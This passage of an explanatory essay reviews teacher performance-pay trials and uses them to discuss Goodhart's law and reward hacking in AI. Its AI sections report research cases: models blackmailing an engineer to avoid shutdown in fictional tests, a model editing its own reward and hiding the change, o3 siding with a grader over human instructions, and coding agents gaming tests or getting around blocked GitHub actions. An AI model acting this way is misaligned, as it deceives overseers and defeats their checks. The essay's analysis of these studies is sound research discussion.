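An employer can also pay teachers for attendance. Duflo, Hanna and Ryan (2012), in *Incentives Work*, studied small one-teacher schools in rural Rajasthan, India, where a charity tied pay to the number of days worked. Teachers proved their attendance with date- and time-stamped photographs. Teacher absence fell by 21 percentage points, and pupils' scores rose by 0.17 SD although pay didn't depend on them. The Kenyan prizes had no detectable effect on teacher attendance. Where absence is the main problem, paying for attendance seems a better remedy than paying for exam results.

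*Recruitment, effort, and retention effects of performance contracts for civil servants* (Leaver, Ozier and colleagues, 2021) compared two teacher contracts in 164 Rwandan schools. One gave a bonus of about 15% of a year's salary to the top fifth of teachers in each district, judged on their pupils' test-score percentiles and their own attendance, lesson preparation and classroom teaching. The other gave every teacher a fifth of that sum. The two contracts cost the same on average, so higher total pay cannot explain the results.

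The performance contract raised pupils' learning by 0.16 SD in the second year and by 0.11 SD on average over both years. Among newly hired teachers, attendance was 8 percentage points higher, although it had been close to 90% to begin with, and observers rated their teaching 0.10 points higher on a four-point scale. Teachers on this contract were no more likely to quit. These results are more encouraging than the Kenyan ones, but no group received a bonus for scores alone, so the trial cannot show that rewarding conduct made the difference. The lesson ratings also counted towards the bonus, so teachers had a reason to perform well while being observed.

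### Harm to what nobody measures

The best evidence that score-based pay can do harm comes from a network of private schools in Pakistan. *Essays on Personnel Economics in Low-Income Countries* (Brown, 2021) reports a trial, run with Tahir Andrabi, that covered 243 schools and about 7,000 teachers. Some schools based raises on pupils' test scores, some based them on the principal's judgement of the teacher, and some gave every teacher the same raise.

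Raises based on test scores and raises decided by principals improved scores equally, but the score-based raises harmed pupils' social and emotional development. Observers saw more test preparation and punitive discipline in schools with score-based raises, while teaching methods improved in schools where principals decided. The Kenyan study found no visible damage, but it did not measure social and emotional development.

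Such harm may matter a great deal for children's later lives. Sievertsen describes work by Kirabo Jackson, who found that behaviour, including absences and suspensions, predicted later outcomes better than test scores did. Teachers who were good at raising scores did not necessarily improve behaviour.

In the same Pakistani schools, Brown found that managers showed more gender bias when their ratings affected pay, and less when they observed a teacher more often. These were also private schools, whose principals answer to an owner, and that may matter. A principal in a Kenyan government school, with no power over pay and little over dismissal, might have found it easier to rate everyone highly.

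### What the pattern supports

Kenya's result on the NGO exam was disappointing, but bonuses of a few per cent of salary have raised learning in several poor countries. In India, the gains extended to new questions and other subjects. However, Mbiti and colleagues cite a 2021 review in which Breeding and colleagues found that most schemes brought little or no improvement in learning, and often blamed weak design.

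It is harder to say which design features matter most. Individual bonuses did better than group bonuses in the one trial here that compared them directly, and the five-year results suggest the same. The evidence for combining bonuses with school funding is also good, though it comes from a single country. Most other explanations rest on comparisons between trials that differ in many ways, including the pupils' ages, the exam and the country.

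In Kenya, Tanzania and Kentucky, gains on the rewarded test were larger than gains elsewhere. In Tanzania the true improvement was probably less than half the gain on the rewarded test, and in Pakistan no test score would have revealed the harm. Anyone who introduces such a bonus therefore needs a separate measure, with no money attached, to find out its effects.

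## What does the experiment show about Goodhart's law, and does it carry over to AI?

AI developers also reward performance on a proxy. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, a reward function scores them, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Sometimes a system scores well without doing what its designers intended, which researchers call reward hacking or specification gaming. In one case, OpenAI rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, and it learned to go in circles hitting targets for points instead of finishing the race.

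The Kenyan trial is weak support for the common comparison between teaching to the test and Goodhart's law in AI. It shows at most a mild form of the law, under conditions quite unlike those of AI training.

### The example in AI research

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare a reward function to an employment contract, since both inevitably leave things out. They borrow the teacher example from Holmstrom and Milgrom, who argued that a fixed salary can be better than pay for test scores if the bonus would draw teachers away from goals like creative problem-solving. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that designers of a self-driving car may have to reward speed, which is easy to reward, less than they could, so that the weaker signals about cooperation with other drivers, which is hard to reward, still affect how the car drives.

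Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024), a post about language models that tampered with their own rewards, opens with teachers who prepare pupils for exams at the expense of their broader education. *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (2018) calls standardised testing a "canonical example" of a proxy that people can raise by learning the material, learning test tricks or cheating.

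All three use the general idea, which does not depend on what happened in Kenya. When AI papers cite evidence from education, they tend to cite other work. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) cites a 2008 book on testing by Daniel Koretz, and so does *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2024), a review of failing proxies in many fields, including AI. AI research seems to rarely, if ever, cite the Kenyan trial as evidence, so doubts about the trial's results do little to weaken the arguments there.

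### Which kind of Goodhart effect?

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four ways that optimizing for a proxy can break its link with the goal. The table applies them to the Kenyan schools.

| Variant | How the link breaks | In Kenya |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Choosing the highest scores also means choosing the luckiest | Some prize-winning schools were probably lucky as well as good |
| Extremal | Extreme scores arise in conditions where the old link no longer holds | Unlikely, because scores rose so little |
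| Causal | The person who set the target changes the score, or something connected with it, directly | Would apply if the charity had paid the exam fees itself |
| Adversarial | Someone with other goals raises the score in a way that weakens the link | Exam-taking, coaching and the one known case of cheating |

The adversarial variant includes what Manheim and Garrabrant call the cobra effect, after a supposed reward for dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed them. In this effect, someone responds to an incentive by raising the score through a cause that the person in charge had ignored or assumed was constant. Coaching in multiple-choice technique fits well, but exam-taking fits only partly, because the charity had deliberately made it count toward the score.

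"Adversarial" sounds harsher than necessary, because a Kenyan teacher who persuaded parents to pay for the exam was following the rules and may have thought that taking it was good for the child.

Under Manheim and Garrabrant's definition, a Goodhart effect occurs only if the statistical link between proxy and goal collapses. A higher average score is not enough to show a collapse. The clearest sign that the link weakened in Kenya is that most of the gain on the prize formula came from more pupils taking the exam. If a prize school and a comparison school had the same formula score in 1999, the pupils who took the exam in the prize school would have had lower marks on average. The formula was still of some use as a guide to marks, but it had become less reliable.

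### Useless or harmful?

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which pushing the proxy further does nothing for the goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal. The Kenyan results fit the weak form at most, because no measured outcome got significantly worse and pupils may have learned something. The harm from score-based raises in Pakistan is a better example of the strong form.

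El-Mhamdi and Hoang's model shows what can make the difference. They write the measure as

*M* = *G* + *ξ*,

where *G* is the true goal and *ξ* is an error unrelated to it. They then keep only the options with the highest *M* and ask whether *M* still predicts *G* among them. If both *G* and the errors follow a bell curve, the link fades very slowly. If huge errors are much more common than huge values of *G*, the options with the very best scores are mostly the ones with the biggest errors, and a higher score can even predict a worse outcome.

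Even with a correlation of 0.9 between measure and goal, the rule of thumb for the dangerous case is to select no fewer than the top 49%. Selecting only the top 1% safely would take a correlation of 0.99995. The Kenyan trial is a poor guide to this danger, because no mark can exceed 100 and the average gain on the government exam was under two marks.

### How far can one push a proxy?

In another model, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell published in 2020, people value several features of the world, the proxy includes only some of them, and resources are limited. Anyone who maximises the proxy will eventually push every omitted feature to its lowest possible value, because the resources used for those features could increase the proxy instead.

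The lowest possible value may not be a disaster, however. Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, illustrates this with two goods, *x* and *y*, neither of which can fall below zero. Total value is *x* + *y*, the proxy is *x* alone, and the budget is

2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20.

Each further unit of a good takes twice as many resources as the one before. The proxy is highest when *y* = 0 and 2ˣ = 19, which makes *x* about 4.25. Total value is then also about 4.25, whereas the best possible total is 6.64, with *x* and *y* both at 3.32.

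Whether that counts as harm depends on the starting point. The third column below adds a step to Neth's example by showing the total if one first spends the unused budget on *x* and leaves *y* alone.

| Start (*x*, *y*) | Value at the start | Value once the spare budget is used up | Value when *x* is as high as possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | 4 | 6 | 4.25 |
| (3, 3) | 6 | 6.58 | 4.25 |

Maximising the proxy is slightly better than doing nothing when starting from (2, 2), but much worse when starting from (3, 3). In both cases, value on this path rises at first and falls only once increasing *x* further requires reducing *y*.

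Kenyan teachers had plenty of spare working time. A fifth of them were absent on a typical day, so they could add coaching without giving up any teaching. The experiment, which offered small prizes over two years, would then show only what happens before coaching starts to displace teaching. It would be little help in predicting what would happen if a teacher's whole income depended on scores.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell relied on a condition that fails whenever there is a limit to how bad things can get. Neth proposes replacing it with Actual Balance, which holds if the world now has some amount of a feature that the proxy omits, and losing all of it would leave us worse off than today no matter what else improved. In the example, Actual Balance holds at (3, 3) but not at (2, 2).

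The condition probably holds for schools too, since few people would give up everything children learn beyond exam technique in return for perfect marks. But it predicts harm only when someone pushes the proxy to its maximum, and two years of rewarding teachers with prizes such as suits and tea sets did not bring exam scores close to that point.

One of Neth's remedies is to stop as soon as true value starts to fall, which requires knowing only the direction of change, not the level. In principle, the NGO exam could have shown the charity that direction, but with 100 schools it was too imprecise.

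### Similar results in AI

AI developers use held-out tests, which play no part in training, for the same purpose as the NGO exam. Anthropic had found that in fictional dilemmas, its Claude models and others sometimes did things like blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) worked on this problem in *Teaching Claude Why*. Training on prompts very similar to the test made blackmail much rarer but did not improve results on a held-out assessment. Training on stories about admirable AIs and documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave, did improve alignment, although this material looked nothing like the tests.

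This is clearer than the Kenyan evidence in one respect, because it compares narrow practice with broader teaching, and the broader teaching carried over. The Kenyan trial had no group of teachers rewarded for teaching more broadly.

The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* describes a similar gap in research done by AI. Nine copies of Claude got a near-perfect score on an alignment task in five days, well ahead of the human researchers. When Anthropic applied the winning method to its production model, it found no statistically significant improvement, though, as with the NGO exam, that does not prove the benefit was zero.

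Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, collects measurements of how often models game their tests. In June 2026 the coding-tool company Cursor had an AI auditor review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 Max at a set of programming problems. The auditor judged that in 63% of the successful attempts the model had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out. This resembles Campbell's example of the Texarkana contractors, who taught pupils the answers to the final test. But the figure depends on the auditor's judgement, and without a comparison group the review can't show whether training caused the behaviour.

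In another study in Rogero's collection, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a safety lab, fine-tuned OpenAI's model o3 with assumptions about what users and developers wanted and what the grading program would reward. They then tested what it did when human instructions conflicted with the grader. The model strongly favoured the grader, and did so more as training went on.

In a 2024 experiment, Anthropic trained a model in a series of settings that rewarded increasingly serious cheating, from echoing a user's political views to altering a checklist to hide unfinished work. The researchers then gave it access to a copy of its own code, where it could change its reward. It changed the reward in 45 of 32,768 trials and hid the change in seven of those, although nobody had trained it to tamper. A comparison model trained only to be helpful never tampered in 100,000 trials. The setting was artificial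 and the behaviour was rare, but the experiment shows that learning to game one measure can lead to worse cheating elsewhere. The Kenyan trial couldn't have shown this, since teachers had no way to rewrite the prize formula.

Closing one loophole may not solve the problem, either in schools or in AI. The charity's rule on absent pupils removed one easy way to win but created another. When Alibaba's Qwen team blocked certain actions on the code-sharing site GitHub, its coding agents tried other commands to get around the block.

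### How teachers differ from AI systems

The prizes gave Kenyan teachers a new reason to care about scores but left their other motives in place. In Manheim and Garrabrant's model of an incentive, the agent's new goal is likewise its old goal plus the measure. A prize worth a few per cent of a year's salary, awarded twice, is unlikely to change a teacher's character much. But when an AI system succeeds by hacking its reward, training strengthens its tendency to hack, so the reward changes the system itself.

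People also understand much of what an employer wants without having it written into a contract. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield imagine a worker who earns a fixed sum for every box she carries across a room. If a vase appears in her path, she walks around it, because breaking it could lose her money, damage her reputation or trouble her conscience. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes will ignore the vase. The Kenyan prize rules did not tell teachers to keep up their ordinary lessons, but there is no sign that the teachers neglected them.

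Spelling out the unwritten rule may not be enough to stop an AI system from reward hacking. In 2025, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, varied the instructions in a test, and Rogero reproduces the results. The rate of reward hacking was 80% with the original prompt, 80% when the prompt included a request not to cheat, and 95% when it asked for only methods the task's designer had likely intended.

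Neth argues that Goodhart's law is likely to cause more trouble with AI than with people, because developers often apply far more optimisation pressure and a single system can affect the whole planet. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that the problem appears across a wide range of training environments. It also describes earlier work in which the damage was smaller when the model that assigned the rewards was larger and had more training data, so a better measure can offset some of the extra pressure. The evidence is mixed on whether more capable models do more reward hacking. Rogero cites two studies that mostly found they do and one that found the opposite.

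### Is under-investment unavoidable?

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, argue that reward hacking is inevitable whenever an evaluation misses part of what matters. They adapt Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory to AI, and their main result rests on four assumptions:

- the quality of the work has several dimensions
- the evaluation covers fewer dimensions than that
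- the agent responds to the evaluation
- the agent has finite resources to divide among the dimensions.

Let *w* be the true importance of a dimension, *r* its reward, and *λ* a number between 0 and 1 that states how far the evaluation drives the agent's behaviour. The agent then acts as if the importance of a dimension were

- *λr* + (1 − *λ*)*w* if the evaluation covers it
- (1 − *λ*)*w* if it does not.

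Unmeasured dimensions lose weight relative to measured ones, so they receive less effort than they would in the ideal division of the same budget.

Under-investment may be unavoidable on these assumptions, but it can still be trivial, as an invented example shows. Suppose two tasks are equally important but only one is measured, *w* = *r* = 1, and *e* hours on a task produce 2√*e* units of value. The best use of 10 hours is five on each task, which produces 8.94 units. If *λ* = 0.5, the agent spends eight hours on the measured task and two on the other, and value falls to 8.49. If *λ* = 0.1, the loss is only about 0.1%.

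The Kenyan experiment easily meets the first three assumptions, because teaching has many dimensions, the exam covered only some of them, and teachers responded to the prizes. Teachers' time was also finite, but Wang and Huang assume that the agent always uses its whole budget. Many Kenyan teachers were absent from school, so a bonus could increase total effort as well as redirect it. In the example with *λ* = 0.5, raising total effort from 10 hours to 11.1 would bring value back to 8.94, although the unmeasured task would still get only 2.2 hours.

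The theorem compares the agent with an ideal one, not with the same agent before the reward, so it does not imply that a bonus makes schools worse than they were, or that training on an imperfect measure makes an AI system worse. Wang and Huang also accept that work on a measured quality can improve a related unmeasured one, which shrinks the shortfall. For example, better reading seems to have helped the Indian pupils in science.

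Their argument is more worrying for AI agents that use many tools than for teachers, because developers need to check whether the tools work well together. Ten tools form 45 pairs and 20 tools form 190, so evaluation budgets may not keep up, whereas a teacher's job does not grow in this way.

### The case for and against the analogy

The best argument for applying the trial to AI is that the same mechanism may be at work there as in schools. John and colleagues argue that pressure on a proxy builds up whenever rewards or selection depend on it and there are many ways to raise it without serving the goal. Both conditions held in Kenya and hold in much of AI training, and the pressure can build without anyone intending harm.

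The trial's design is also worth copying because it included a comparison group and collected enough detail to show where the gain came from. AI developers can break down a rising score in the same way, and can improve on the NGO exam by using a held-out test with the same format and subject as the rewarded one.

But the same mechanism can cause different amounts of damage in different settings. John and colleagues stress that proxies often fail only partly and that other pressures can limit the failure. The Kenyan teachers were offered small prizes and had time to spare and motives of their own, all of which probably limited the damage.

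This makes the trial easy to dispute as evidence about AI. A sceptic can answer a warning that AI systems will game their rewards by pointing out that teaching got no worse and that scores on the unrewarded national exam seem to have risen. Anyone who cites the trial as reassurance faces the objection that AI training applies much more pressure, to systems without a teacher's other motives. Direct experiments on AI are better evidence for either claim, not least because researchers can run tens of thousands of trials, while the Kenyan study had 100 schools.
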